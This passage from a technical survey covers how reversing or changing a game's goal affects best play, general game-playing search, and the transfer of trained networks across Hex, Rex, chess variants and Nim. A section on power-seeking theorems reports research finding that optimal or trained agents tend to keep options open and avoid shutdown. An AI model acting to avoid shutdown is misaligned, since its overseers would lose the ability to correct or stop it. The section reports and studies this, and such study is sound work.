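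In ordinary Hex the first player can always win, which John Nash proved by contradiction. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win too, which is a contradiction. Since Hex has no draws, the first player must have the winning strategy.

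Lagarias and Sleator prove in *Who Wins Misère Hex?* that the second player wins Rex on boards with an odd number of rows and the first player wins on boards with an even number. The first player wins ordinary Hex on boards of every size, so reversing the goal changes the winner on an 11×11 board but not on a 10×10 one.

Their proof shows that the losing side can always delay defeat until the board is full. A stone can complete only a chain of its own colour, so if the game lasts that long, whoever fills the last cell loses. This is the first player if the number of cells is odd and the second player if it is even.

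Lagarias and Sleator adapt Nash's argument to show that the delay is always possible. Suppose the winning side had a strategy that always ended the game with at least one cell empty. The other side could copy it while pretending that one of its own stones was missing. The extra stone does no harm, even though connecting loses in Rex, because it cannot undo a chain the opponent has already completed. The guaranteed empty cell ensures that the copying player never runs out of moves. Both sides would then have a winning strategy, which is impossible. The argument needs a small adjustment when the copying player moves second.

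Like Nash's proof, this one shows who wins without giving the winning moves. The main exception Lagarias and Sleator knew of was Ronald Evans's result that the first player can win on even boards by opening in an acute corner. We therefore can't tell from the theory how often the same move is good in both Hex and Rex. A position can have the same winner under both goals but different winning moves, as the 64 Nim positions with one large heap show.

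### AlphaZero's chess under ten sets of rules

In chess, the closest approximation to best play comes from a very strong program trained separately on each set of rules. Tomašev and colleagues trained one network for classical chess and one for each of the nine variants, using the same settings and a million training steps for each. For every version, they collected 10,000 games at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. To make the games differ, they picked the first 20 moves (ten by each side) at random, giving more weight to moves the search ranked higher. They had no independent measure of each network's strength, and assumed that all ten were similarly strong because the rule changes were small.

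The table orders the variants by how far their openings diverge from classical ones. Only the stalemate rule, in bold, changes the goal. White's scores come from the one-second games and count a draw as half a point. Piece values are in pawns.

| Rules | White's score | Opening entropy | Divergence from classical | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 51.8% | 28.58 | – | 5.63 | 9.50 |
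| **Stalemate wins** | 53.0% | 29.01 | 2.59 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 27.94 | 5.24 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| No castling for the first ten moves | 51.0% | 27.97 | 7.17 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawns may also move two squares from the third rank | 53.6% | 31.63 | 10.35 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Pawns may step back | 51.1% | 32.30 | 11.70 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 56.8% | 27.89 | 11.89 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
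| No castling | 53.3% | 27.65 | 13.19 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Pawns move only one square | 51.6% | 38.95 | 20.28 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Pawns may step sideways | 52.8% | 34.16 | 24.23 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

White's advantage shrinks with more thinking time. At one minute per move, White scored 50.8% in classical chess and 51.1% when stalemate counted as a win, a difference that chance could easily produce in 1,000 games. Draws also became more common in every version as thinking time increased. Tomašev and colleagues think this suggests that all ten versions may be draws with perfect play. If so, none of the nine rule changes affects the result of perfect play, although some greatly change how to play.

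The researchers estimated the number of plausible openings from the entropy of the network's move probabilities, without search, over the first 20 moves, counting each player's move separately. Classical chess had an entropy of 28.58, which corresponds to about 2.6 trillion equally likely openings. The equivalent figure was 4 trillion when stalemate wins and 82,000 trillion when pawns move only one square. However, two games could have the same entropy and share no good openings.

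Divergence compares the openings that one network is likely to play with those of another, by averaging the logarithm of how much less likely they are under the second network. A value of 2.59 means that a typical classical opening is about 13 times less likely under the network trained with stalemate counted as a win. For the network trained with sideways pawn moves, the factor is about 33 billion. These figures are not perfectly comparable, because the measure becomes infinite if an opening is illegal under the second set of rules, so each comparison starts from the version with fewer legal moves. Classical chess and the stalemate variant have the same legal moves, so that pair can be measured in both directions, which gives 2.59 and 2.50.

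They also estimated how many extra moves a classical player would have to consider to cover the choices of a player trained on each variant. They converted each network's probabilities into an effective number of candidate moves, so that three equally likely moves count as three. The number of extra moves is the effective number for the two networks' combined preferences minus the number for the classical network alone. In the variant where stalemate counts as a win, this difference starts near zero and moves away from it slowly as the opening continues. In the variant where pawns can move only one square, the difference is large from the first move. That variant's network gave 60% of its probability to four one-square pawn moves, to which the classical network gave a total of 13%.

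By these measures, the change of goal had the smallest effect of the nine, but they cover only the opening, when stalemate is furthest away. The comparison also lacks a second classical network trained from a different random start. Two such networks would disagree somewhat, so part of the 2.59 may be unrelated to stalemate.

The change of goal no longer has the smallest effect when measured by piece values, which cover whole games. Tomašev and colleagues estimated these values by predicting each game's result from the difference in piece counts alone. When stalemate wins, the value of a rook falls from 5.63 pawns to 4.76, which is a bigger fall than banning castling produces and close to the effect of letting pawns move backward. A plausible reason is that an extra pawn is worth more when it wins endings that used to be drawn. But the estimates have no margins of error, and the figure of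 5.63 for classical chess is slightly above the usual range of 4.5 to 5.5, so the true fall may be smaller.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who reviewed the games, also found the main differences in the endgame. He thought the openings and middlegames were very similar to those of ordinary chess, but some basic endings, such as king and pawn against king, changed from draws to wins. Stalemate decided 37.2% of the games that had a winner. That figure overstates stalemate's importance, because AlphaZero often gave stalemate when it could have given checkmate, since both counted as wins.

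A single mild change of goal cannot show that goals generally matter less to best play than dynamics do. In both the chess results and the Nim count, changing the goal barely changed early play but mattered near the end. Allowing pawns to step sideways, which changes the dynamics instead, affects the choice of moves from the start.

### Where the goal ends and the dynamics begin

The same rule change can often be described as a change to either the goal or the dynamics. Gurvich and Ho show that adding a single compulsory move at the end turns a misère game into a normal one. The opponent of whoever would have moved last now makes the extra move and wins. Described this way, the misère game has the same goal as the normal game but different dynamics.

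Stalemate can be redescribed in a similar way. Suppose the goal of chess were to capture the king, and players could legally leave their king exposed. A stalemated player who still had any piece to move would have to expose the king and lose it. Those stalemates would then be wins under the ordinary goal, and classical chess would need a special rule to make them draws. Two of the five variants that change pawn moves also change when a game can end. To prevent endless games, chess allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and in these two variants Tomašev and colleagues stopped backward and sideways pawn moves from resetting that count.

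A workable test is to write both versions of the game as trees of possible moves. If the trees are identical and only the payoffs at the ends of the branches differ, only the goal has changed. Nim and Hex both pass this test. Adding a compulsory last move fails it, but only trivially, because the player has no choice about that move.

Redescribing the reversal as an extra move doesn't make the new game easier to play. When a position consists of several independent parts, the extra move has to come once, after all the parts have finished. Gurvich and Ho point out that adding an extra move to each part produces a different game. A player therefore still can't analyse the parts separately and combine the results by the nim-sum, the method that makes the normal game easy.

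## Search and rules of thumb that work for many goals

When a new goal changes the best moves, a player has to find the new ones. Some methods can do this for almost any goal, and researchers in general game playing tested many of them at a yearly international competition from 2005 to 2016.

### The Game Description Language

The organisers described each game in the Game Description Language (GDL), a form of logic with a few reserved words. The word *init* introduces the facts of the starting position, *legal* the permitted moves, *next* the results of a move, and *terminal* the conditions that end play. These rules define the game's dynamics. A separate word, *goal*, assigns each player a payoff from 0 to 100. In noughts and crosses, the crosses player gets 100 for a line of crosses, 0 for a line of noughts and 50 for a full board without a line. Swapping the 100s and 0s for both players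 turns the game into its misère version without changing any other rule.

Programs typically had ten minutes to analyze the description before play began. Clune (2007) points out in *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing* that GDL has no built-in concept of a board or of pieces that move and capture. A description of chess defines all of these with logical statements, which the program has to interpret without help.

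### Monte Carlo tree search on a very small game

According to Goldwaser and Thielscher (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing*, every competition winner from 2007 onwards except the last used some version of UCT, short for *upper confidence bound on trees*. UCT is Monte Carlo tree search without a neural network. It stores a growing tree of positions and repeats four steps:

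1. Starting from the current position, move down the stored tree. In each position s, choose the move a with the highest score on the formula below.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, add one new position to it.
3. From there, play random legal moves to the end of the game.
4. Look up the payoff and use it to update the averages and counts of every position on the path.

The formula is

V(δ(s,a)) + C·√(ln N(s)/N(s,a))

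Here δ(s,a) is the position after move a, and V is that position's average result so far for the player choosing the move. The visit counts N and the constant C work as in the Hex system of Anthony and colleagues, whose formula also had a term for the network.

In Nim with one heap of two objects and one heap of one, the first player has three possible moves. Taking the single object leaves a heap of two, and the opponent can then take one or both. Taking one object from the pair leaves two single objects, so the first player is certain to take the last object. Taking the whole pair leaves one object, which the opponent has to take.

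Let a win count 1, a loss 0, and C be 1. The search first tries each move once. Suppose that in the random game after the first move, the opponent takes both objects. If taking the last object wins, the three results are 0, 1 and 0. The second move now scores 1 + √(ln 3) = 2.05 and each of the others 1.05, so the search tries the second move again. Its bonus shrinks with every try while the others' bonuses grow, and the search returns to one of the other moves on the twelfth simulation.

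If taking the last object loses, the same three random games give 1, 0 and 1. Suppose the search breaks the tie between the first and third moves by returning to the first. It then tries the opponent's other reply, which beats the first player, and the first move's average drops to 0.5. From then on the search concentrates on the third move.

| First move | Tries in 11 simulations if the last object wins | Tries if the last object loses |
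|---|---|---|
| Take the single object | 1 | 2 |
| Cut the pair to one | **9** | 1 |
| Take the pair | 1 | **8** |

UCT tried the correct move most often under each goal. The two runs used the same code and differed only in the payoffs at the end of the game, so switching goals in UCT requires only replacing those payoffs and searching again.

### The price of starting without knowledge

This flexibility comes with weaker play, as Anthony and colleagues' Hex matches showed. To measure the gap in other games, Goldwaser and Thielscher built Generalised AlphaZero, which applies AlphaZero-style training to any game written in GDL. They trained a separate network for each of four games and regularly tested it against UCT, giving each side two seconds per move.

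In Breakthrough, a race to get a piece across a 6×6 board, the trained player beat UCT in 49 or 50 games out of 50 after 400 games of self-play. Random games of Breakthrough are long, so UCT ran fewer simulations in its two seconds per move. When Goldwaser and Thielscher instead gave both players 200 simulations per move, the result hardly changed, although UCT then had three to eight times as long.

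The trained players' advantage was smaller in Connect-4, where there are fewer moves to choose from. In Babel, where three players build a tower together, three copies of UCT always did at least as well as three trained players. Goldwaser and Thielscher think this is because the copies of UCT tended to make matching moves, which suited the game. So in this set of games, search without learned knowledge was much weaker in the competitive ones, most clearly those with many moves to consider.

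Training took far longer than the competition's ten-minute start clock allowed. The 400 games of Breakthrough took just over ten hours, though the network was already beating UCT comfortably after one hour. McEwan and Thielscher put the training time needed to beat UCT at one to seven hours, depending on the game, which is 6 to 42 times the start clock. They put a full training run at 10 to 30 hours. Goldwaser and Thielscher used one desktop computer with a single graphics card and expected faster hardware to bring some games within the limit. They also saw no reason to define a general player by the rules of one competition. But the network has to be trained again for each new goal unless something carries over from the old one, whereas UCT can be used immediately.

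Generality also slowed the simulations. A GDL program must make logical deductions to find the legal moves in every position. In *Regular Games*, Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues (2026) give this slowness as one reason GDL lost popularity. Ludii, one of GDL's successors, builds common features of games into the language. Miernik and colleagues' own system, Regular Games, compiles game descriptions into fast code and is typically 10 to 20 times faster than Ludii. A faster system lets UCT run more simulations in the same time, whatever the goal.

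### Rules of thumb from the description

The winners of the first two competitions, Cluneplayer and Fluxplayer, instead used the start clock to build a formula for judging unfinished positions, then searched with it.

Cluneplayer plays random games and looks for quantities that change gradually from move to move, such as the number of red pieces. It combines them into estimates of three things:

- *Payoff* (P): the result that the position points to, on the scale from 0 to 100.
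- *Control* (C): the player's legal moves minus the opponent's, divided by the largest total seen.
- *Termination* (T): the chance that the game is over.

The value of a position is then

v = T·P + (1 − T)·[S_C·(50 + 50C) + S_P·P]

where S_C and S_P are weights that add up to 1 and favour whichever estimate fluctuates less. Control is a mobility heuristic, meaning a rule that prefers positions with more available moves. It depends only on the dynamics.

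Clune tested the method on cylinder checkers, a version of checkers where the sides of the board join up and the payoff depends on the difference in pieces. The program estimated payoff as P = 50 + 10 × (lead in pieces of all kinds). Its estimate of control rose by 0.087 for each extra king and 0.042 for each extra ordinary piece. It gave payoff a weight of 0.341 and control a weight of 0.659.

From these figures we can calculate what would happen if the goal were to have fewer pieces than the opponent. The random games, and therefore control, termination and both weights, would stay the same. Only P would change, to 50 − 10 × (lead in pieces). Early in the game, when T is close to zero, the values are as follows.

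| One extra | From payoff | From control | Total, original goal | Total, reversed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary piece | ±3.4 | +1.4 | +4.8 | −2.0 |
| King | ±3.4 | +2.9 | +6.3 | −0.5 |

If the goal were reversed, the program would try to lose its ordinary pieces but would give up its kings much less readily, because kings leave it more choices.

In chess, Clune's program found no gradual quantity connected with checkmate, so its formula consisted only of control. It still assigned value to pieces, because they provide moves, and ranked them in the usual order from queen down to pawn. The proportions were poor, with a rook worth almost as much as a queen and a pawn worth only a twenty-fourth of a queen, compared with the traditional ninth. If the goal were to be checkmated, the formula would be exactly the same, and the change would affect only the search near the end of the game.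 Uri Blass and H. G. Muller's argument about losing on purpose implies that using the same formula for both goals is roughly right.

Clune compared the method with a very crude alternative, an otherwise identical program that judged each position as if the game had just ended. The method won by average scores of 100 to 0 in chess, 75 to 25 in Othello and 59 to 41 in cylinder checkers, where counting pieces already works well.

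Fluxplayer (Schiffel and Thielscher, 2007) derives its formula for scoring positions from the goal itself, so it can produce a new formula for a new goal without training. Suppose the goal is to stack block A on B, B on C, and C on the table. In ordinary logic, this statement is false until all three parts are true. Fluxplayer uses fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth, so a position with two parts in place scores higher than a position with one. The program also avoids ending the game until it has reached the goal.

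The method works only if the goal describes something that builds up gradually. In more than 70 matches at the 2006 competition, Fluxplayer scored above its average in games where the goal listed concrete facts or rewarded partial success. It did poorly when the facts in the goal were the same in every position it could search. Many of those games end when a player has no legal moves, so the rule about avoiding the end of the game becomes a mobility heuristic.

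### Give-away checkers and losing chess

Mobility might therefore be useful under many goals, while the value of material depends on the goal. Give-away checkers is a good test because it has the same moves as checkers but the reverse goal. A player wins by losing every piece or by having no legal move.

Mańdziuk, Kusiak and Walędzik (2007), in *Evolutionary-based heuristic generators for checkers and give-away checkers*, found that the obvious strategy for give-away checkers, losing pieces as fast as possible, works badly because a single remaining piece has very few moves. They show a position in which White has one piece left against Black's four. White has two possible moves, and after either one Black places its pieces in White's path one after another. Captures are compulsory, so White has to take all four and loses.

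The researchers then used an evolutionary algorithm to find better formulas for both games. It started with random weights for features such as the number of pieces, the number of movable pieces and their distance from promotion, then repeatedly combined the weights that worked best. The researchers tested the give-away checkers formulas against a search that used no knowledge except the goal and treated every unfinished position as a draw. When both sides searched ten turns ahead, counting each player's turns separately, 9 of the 15 formulas took at least 75% of the points in 20-game matches. When the side using the formula searched only six turns ahead and its opponent still searched ten, 12 of the 15 took between 55% and 77.5%.

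The same features and learning method served both goals, but each goal needed its own weights. Most of these weights made up for four turns of lookahead. Mańdziuk and colleagues also had trouble deciding how to value material in give-away checkers. The simplest formulas worked better with separate weights for the two players' pieces, which they attribute to the conflict between losing pieces and staying mobile.

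That conflict is sharper in *losing chess*, where the king is an ordinary piece, captures are compulsory, and the first player to lose every piece wins. Suppose it is White's turn, White has only a rook on a1, and Black has two pawns, on a5 and h6. White is closer to having no pieces, and the rook can reach far more squares than the pawns. But the rook has to capture the pawn on a5. Black then advances the other pawn to h5, the rook has to capture that too, and Black wins.

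A count of the squares that each piece could reach would favour White in this position, and so would a count of pieces with the sign reversed. A count of legal moves correctly favours Black, who would have two, while White has only one because capture is compulsory. Cluneplayer's control measure counts legal moves, so it might adapt better to losing chess than a fixed table of piece values would, but one constructed position cannot show how often this works. Compulsory capture also makes both losing chess and Losers Chess imperfect tests of a change of goal.

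### Values attached to shapes in the game tree

Cluneplayer and Fluxplayer start afresh with every game. In *General Game Learning using Knowledge Transfer*, Banerjee and Stone (2007) tried to carry knowledge from one game to another by describing positions in terms not specific to any game. Their program looks at the position after its own move and expands the tree by one reply and one further move of its own. It labels each position in that tree as a win, a loss, a draw or unfinished, then merges branches that look alike. One of the resulting tree shapes is a fork, where the program can win on its next turn whatever the opponent does.

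The program found twelve such shapes in noughts and crosses and gave each the average value of the positions where it occurred. It then learned small versions of Connect-4, Go and Othello, using these values as first estimates wherever the same shapes appeared. Banerjee and Stone report that it learned to play well sooner than a program without transferred values.

*Value Function Transfer for General Game Playing*, an earlier paper by Banerjee, Kuhlmann and Stone that used a similar method, reported high scores almost from the start in a small capturing version of Go, probably because using the shapes involved looking further ahead than the opponent did. To test this simpler explanation, the 2007 experiments included a learner that searched to the same depth but used no transferred values. The transferred values still sped up learning against some opponents, because they reflected how those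 opponents played. One shape was worth 43 out of 100 against a careful opponent and 60 against one that chose badly at decisive moments. So part of what transferred was knowledge of the opponent, which concerns neither the goal nor the dynamics.

Most of the twelve shapes would no longer match if the goal were reversed, even though they are defined only by wins, losses and draws and so seem independent of the goal. In noughts and crosses, a player's own move can win or draw but never lose, so none of the shapes includes a move that immediately loses for the player who makes it. In the misère version, completing a line always loses immediately, so only shapes without a win or a loss could match.

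### Two theorems about most goals

A well-known theorem appears to imply that a rule of thumb such as mobility can't work for many goals. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready considered methods that search for good items in a finite set by examining them one at a time. They proved that all such methods do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the items.

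A game with four possible endings illustrates the proof. If each ending is either a win or a loss, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible goals. Suppose a player examines one ending and finds a win. Eight goals fit that result, and any other ending is a win under exactly four of them. The endings a player has seen never help to predict the rest, so no search order is better than another.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. It gives every goal equal weight, although nearly all of these goals are patternless lists of wins and losses that nobody would play for. It assumes that the searcher learns about the goal only by examining items, whereas a GDL program can read a rule that covers every ending at once. It counts only the different items examined and ignores computation time. It also assumes that there is no opponent. *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), by the same two researchers, proves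 that when a search must produce a champion to face an opponent, some methods beat others on average over all problems.

Knowing the dynamics can help even when the goals have no pattern. Suppose one move in the four-ending game lets the player choose among three of the endings, and another leads straight to the fourth. The first move can win under 14 of the 16 goals, and the second under only 8. If the opponent chooses among the three endings instead, the first move wins under only 2. Cluneplayer's control measure follows the same logic by rewarding a player for having more moves than the opponent.

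In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues proved a general version of this for a single agent. Their theorems cover decision problems with a finite number of states, where the goal gives a reward to each state. They start from any reward function and form a family by reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way. If some relabelling of the states turns all the futures available after action B into futures available after action A, then at least as many members of the family favour A as favour B. When the agent cares only about the long run, it is enough to compare the states in which it can end up.

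In the four-ending example, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the endings, and in 18 of them the best reward is in the group of three. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's dynamics but discarding its score. Staying alive is the better choice under most rewards because Pac-Man can still reach many endings, whereas dying leaves only one. Turner and colleagues define *power* as the average reward an agent could obtain from a state under many different goals. In this sense, an agent that plays optimally seeks power under most goals.

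The two results don't conflict, because the no-free-lunch theorem is about finding out which endings are good and the power-seeking theorem is about keeping endings available. A player who kept three endings open and then chose among them at random would win half the time on average, the same as a player with only one ending. Keeping options open helps only if the player can later identify the good ones, which requires knowledge of the goal.

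Applying the second theorem to trained systems is controversial because the theorem describes optimal policies, and trained systems are not optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, partly answers this objection by extending the result to many imperfect ways of making decisions. The decision-maker must be *retargetable*, meaning that adjusting its parameters can redirect it to different outcomes, with enough settings leading to the larger group of outcomes. Applying the extended theorem requires showing that a real training process meets this condition.

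The theorem's claim about "most" goals is a count of reward functions, and the goals that people choose or that training produces are not a random sample of them. For example, Lake and colleagues included dying as quickly as possible in their list of Frostbite goals. That goal is in the minority for which giving up every option is the best play, but a designer could still choose it. The count also depends on what a goal can reward. If goals could reward each sequence of button presses separately, including presses after Pac-Man's death, dying would leave as many sequences available as surviving, and most goals would no longer favor survival.

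Turner later argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a system with a reward doesn't necessarily make it pursue that reward. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár partly addressed this problem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assumed that training gives an agent a goal consistent with the rewards it received, and that the agent pursues this goal well. They proved that, under these assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid being shut down in a new situation.

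For board games, the theorem's main limitation is that it doesn't include an opponent. An opponent can count as part of the dynamics only if it plays the same way whatever the player's goal is. In a game such as Hex or chess, changing the player's goal also changes the opponent's moves, so the futures being compared don't stay fixed.

### Search methods written by language models

People designed UCT and its many variants by hand. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models write new ones. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

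They split each player into two parts. The *mechanism* decides how to divide the search among moves and how to combine the results, and it is the same code for every game. The *knowledge* is specific to a game. It suggests promising moves and estimates the value of positions, and in card games it also guesses what the opponents hold. The two parts evolved at the same time in separate archives. To stop a poor mechanism from getting credit for good knowledge, the researchers compared it with PUCT, the search method used in AlphaZero, while giving both the same knowledge. They scored the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

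(new score − PUCT's score) / (best possible score − PUCT's score)

Li and colleagues evolved the mechanisms on 50 games, then compared them with 15 established search methods, allowing 50 milliseconds per move. They ranked all 16 in each game. The table gives averages over five separate evolutionary runs.

| Test games | Number | Share in which the new mechanism ranked above PUCT |
|---|---|---|
| Used during evolution | 50 | 65% |
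| Designed by people, not used before | 19 | 62% |
| Generated by computer from written rules | 360 | 70% |
| With knowledge from trained neural networks | 17 | 53% |

The advantage carried over to unfamiliar games, but it was moderate, and with neural networks it was too small to distinguish from chance. PUCT did at least as well in roughly a third of the other games. An overall advantage is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, because even 360 computer-generated games are a tiny and orderly selection from all possible games.

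One of the evolved mechanisms explores more widely when a player has more legal moves or cannot see the whole position. The researchers removed its components one at a time and found that none helped in every set of games. The clearest benefit of a better mechanism appeared in Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, without any evolved knowledge. With 100 simulations, the new mechanism was harder for a perfect opponent to exploit than PUCT with 1,000.

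With the evolved knowledge added, the new players scored between 32% and 41% at Othello against specialised engines on their weakest settings, at most 10% at Go on a 9×9 board and at most 7% at chess. The engines won nearly every game on medium and high settings. Li and colleagues conclude that search can improve on a player's knowledge of the value of positions but cannot make up for missing knowledge.

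None of these tests changed a game's goal while keeping its dynamics the same. After such a change, the mechanism would need no editing, since it already runs unaltered on games with different goals, but the knowledge would have to change, as would AlphaZero's policy and value function. For the 19 unfamiliar games designed by people, Li and colleagues generated several new sets of knowledge directly from the rules and held a tournament to choose the best, which avoided repeating the resource-intensive evolution.

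## What a network trained for one goal is worth when the goal changes

A search without a network can switch goals as soon as someone replaces the payoffs, but a trained network can't, because it learned its forecasts and move probabilities over hours of self-play for the old goal. The most direct measurements of how useful such a network remains come from Soemers and colleagues, who moved networks between Hex and Rex, and from McEwan and Thielscher, who used variants of Connect-4, Breakthrough and Nim.

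### From Hex to Rex and back

Soemers and colleagues trained AlphaZero-type networks on several versions of each of nine board games. For Hex they used five board sizes, from 7×7 to 19×19, plus Rex on an 11×11 board. All six networks had the same *fully convolutional* design, with 222,464 adjustable parameters each. A fully convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every cell, so it can run on a board of any size.

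After 20 hours of training, each network played against the specialist for every other version. Both sides ran 800 search simulations per move under the rules of the version they were playing. When a Hex network played Rex, its search therefore scored finished games correctly, but the rest of the player was the same as for Hex.

The 11×11 Hex network won none of its games at Rex, and the Rex network won none at Hex. Hex networks for the other four board sizes also won no games at Rex.

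These zeros don't show whether the old training was useless or harmful, because Soemers and colleagues did not report how an untrained network with the same search performs against the specialist. It might also have won nothing. Harm seems likely, because a player that tries to build its own chains at Rex helps its opponent.

Changing the board size hurt performance less than reversing the goal. On a 9×9 board, the network trained on 11×11 Hex won 30% of its games against the network trained on 9×9, a deficit of about 145 Elo points. On a 13×13 board, it won every game against the network trained on that size, but that network had completed fewer rounds of training.

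The researchers then trained each transferred network for another 20 hours on its new game. The network that had started on 11×11 Hex now won 98.33% of its games against the one trained only on Rex. When they randomized the final layers before the extra training, it still won 93%. Randomizing those layers erased the old preferences among moves, so most of the benefit must have come from the inner layers.

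Transfer from Rex to Hex brought no such gain. The network first trained on Rex won 45.33% of its games at 11×11 Hex, or 41% with its final layers reset. Starting from Hex didn't always help at Rex either. A network first trained on 19×19 Hex won only 3.33% of its games at Rex after fine-tuning, and 0.67% with its final layers reset.

These figures come from a 2021 preprint, which a journal version replaced in 2023. In a 2024 summary of the journal version, Soemers and colleagues count 150 pairs of variants, each tested in both directions, and again report both successful and negative transfer.

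### Could the extra hours explain the 98%?

The fine-tuned network had 40 hours of training and its opponent had 20. A Rex network with 40 hours of training might have been stronger still, but the researchers did not train one. Twenty hours on almost any similar game might also have helped.

Results from another game, Diagonal Hex, make that second explanation less likely. Diagonal Hex has the same stones, legal moves and kind of board as Hex, and differs only in its winning patterns. A chain links cells that don't touch, and two such cells count as connected if a single edge of the grid joins a corner of one to a corner of the other.

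The table gives the percentage of 11×11 Rex games that each network won after fine-tuning. Each played the same opponent, a network trained only on Rex.

| Board used for the earlier training | Hex, whole network kept | Hex, final layers reset | Diagonal Hex, first run | Diagonal Hex, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 57 | 87 | 49 | 9 |
| 9×9 | 94 | 96 | 53 | 40 |
| 11×11 | **98** | **93** | 23 | 21 |
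| 13×13 | 57 | 73 | 1 | 1 |
| 19×19 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Soemers and colleagues describe the second Diagonal Hex run as using inner layers resized for the new game. But the networks for Diagonal Hex and Rex were already the same size, so the resizing should have changed nothing, and the run seems to be a repeat of the first.

On every board except the largest, earlier training at Hex helped more than the same number of hours at Diagonal Hex, so the extra hours alone don't explain the 98%. Hex probably helped more because it and Rex depend on the same connections, even though those connections win in Hex and lose in Rex. Connections also win in Diagonal Hex, but they are defined differently. For a network that has time to retrain, learning to recognise a new pattern may be harder than learning that a familiar one is now bad.

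One weakness of this comparison is that the Diagonal Hex networks may have been worse at their own game. For example, the one trained on 11×11 lost 83% of its games on that board to a network transferred from the 9×9 board.

The repeated runs also show how much luck affects a single result. The network from 7×7 Diagonal Hex won 49% of its games at Rex in one run and 9% in the other. The 11×11 Diagonal Hex network, moved to 11×11 Hex, won 6% in one run and 42% in the other. The 45% result for moving from Rex to Hex could therefore easily have been above 50% in another run. The 98% result is more secure, because three other runs from 9×9 and 11×11 Hex gave between 93% and 96%.

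But all of these runs used the same Rex opponent. If its training had gone unusually badly, every figure in the table would be too high. It can't have been hopeless, since it won almost every game against several networks that had also trained on Rex for 20 hours.

### How old training can do lasting harm

In the Hex experiments, negative transfer was worst when the goal had changed and the first network had trained on a large board.

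The 19×19 Hex network played poorly even at its own game, losing 92% to 100% of games to networks transferred from the four smaller boards. Yet after fine-tuning on 11×11 Hex, where the goal stayed the same, it won 45% of games against the specialist, compared with 3% on the same board with the goal reversed. The networks first trained on 13×13 and 19×19 Diagonal Hex lost every game at 13×13 Hex after fine-tuning, while those from 7×7 and 9×9 Diagonal Hex won at least 98%. Changing the goal did less severe damage to networks that had learned their first game well, although the 11×11 Diagonal Hex network lost most of its games at Rex.

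Soemers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why transferring a network from Diagonal Hex to Hex does harm. The rules of connection may differ too much, or the value function may have learned to predict the wrong results. Some versions of Diagonal Hex often end in ties, which are impossible in Hex, so a network that had learned to predict values near zero would have to learn that every position leads to a win or a loss.

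**Wrong outputs are fairly easy to correct.** A value function typically computes its forecast from the features **h** in the last inner layer as

v = tanh(**w**·**h** + b)

where **w** and b are learned numbers and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. Changing the sign of **w** and b reverses every forecast and leaves the features untouched. The reversed forecast isn't correct for Rex in general, but it is roughly right in positions where one side is already certain to complete a chain. Training can improve it from there. This fits the small difference between keeping the final layers and resetting them when the 11×11 Hex network moved to Rex.

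The 19×19 network won even fewer games after its final layers were reset. It should have recovered if wrong outputs were the main cause of the lasting harm, so the cause was probably in the inner layers or in how training continued.

*Self-play can keep a network playing badly.* Just after the switch to Rex, the old network still makes both players build chains, so its new training games include few of the crowded boards that good Rex players reach. The forecasts can start to improve at once, but the move probabilities improve only when the search starts to choose other moves, which depends on better forecasts. A network that already recognises connections may get through this stage quickly, but one that doesn't may keep playing badly against an equally bad copy of itself, with no stronger opponent to expose its mistakes. This account is plausible, but Soemers and colleagues did not examine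 the games or the inner layers to test it.

Their experiments with line-making games show that a conflict between goals doesn't always cause such harm. In Gomoku, a player needs five in a row. In Yavalath, four in a row wins but three in a row loses, so building a line one stone at a time can lose the game. A network trained on Gomoku won about 1% of its Yavalath games before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it won 50% in one experiment and 63% in another. The two games also use boards of different shapes and sizes, so the network had to learn more than a new goal.

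A high score without further training can also mislead. In Broken Line, only diagonal lines count. On a 9×9 square board, a network trained to make lines of five scored 50% when the goal became lines of six, and one trained to make lines of six scored 47% when the goal became lines of five. These scores may not mean that transfer was nearly perfect, because after fine-tuning, nearly all pairs of Broken Line networks scored about 50%, including some that had scored 0% before. Either good players usually draw, or the same side wins every time. A score of 50% would then show only that the transferred player could hold a draw or win from the favourable side.

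### Four kinds of new goal in Connect-4, Breakthrough and Nim

McEwan and Thielscher tested transferred networks on new goals that ranged from adding ways to win to completely reversing the original goal. For each game, they set a threshold of between 25 and 45 wins in 50 games against UCT and counted the rounds of training a network needed to reach it. Soemers and colleagues instead measured how well a transferred network played after a fixed time.

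| New game | What changed | Rounds from scratch | Rounds with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 Zig Zag | A zigzag of four also wins | 400 | 150 |
| Connect-5 | A player needs five in a row | 2,700 | 500 |
| Breakthrough Suicide | Wins and losses change places | 1,500 | 150 |
| Nim with heaps of 2, 2, 10 and 10 | Only the starting position | 500 | 300 |

The biggest proportional saving came in Breakthrough Suicide, which completely reverses the goal. Training took 1,350 fewer rounds of self-play, and at 20 to 80 seconds a round, that saved between 7.5 and 30 hours. The remaining 150 rounds would still take at least 50 minutes, too long for the ten-minute start clock in general game playing competitions.

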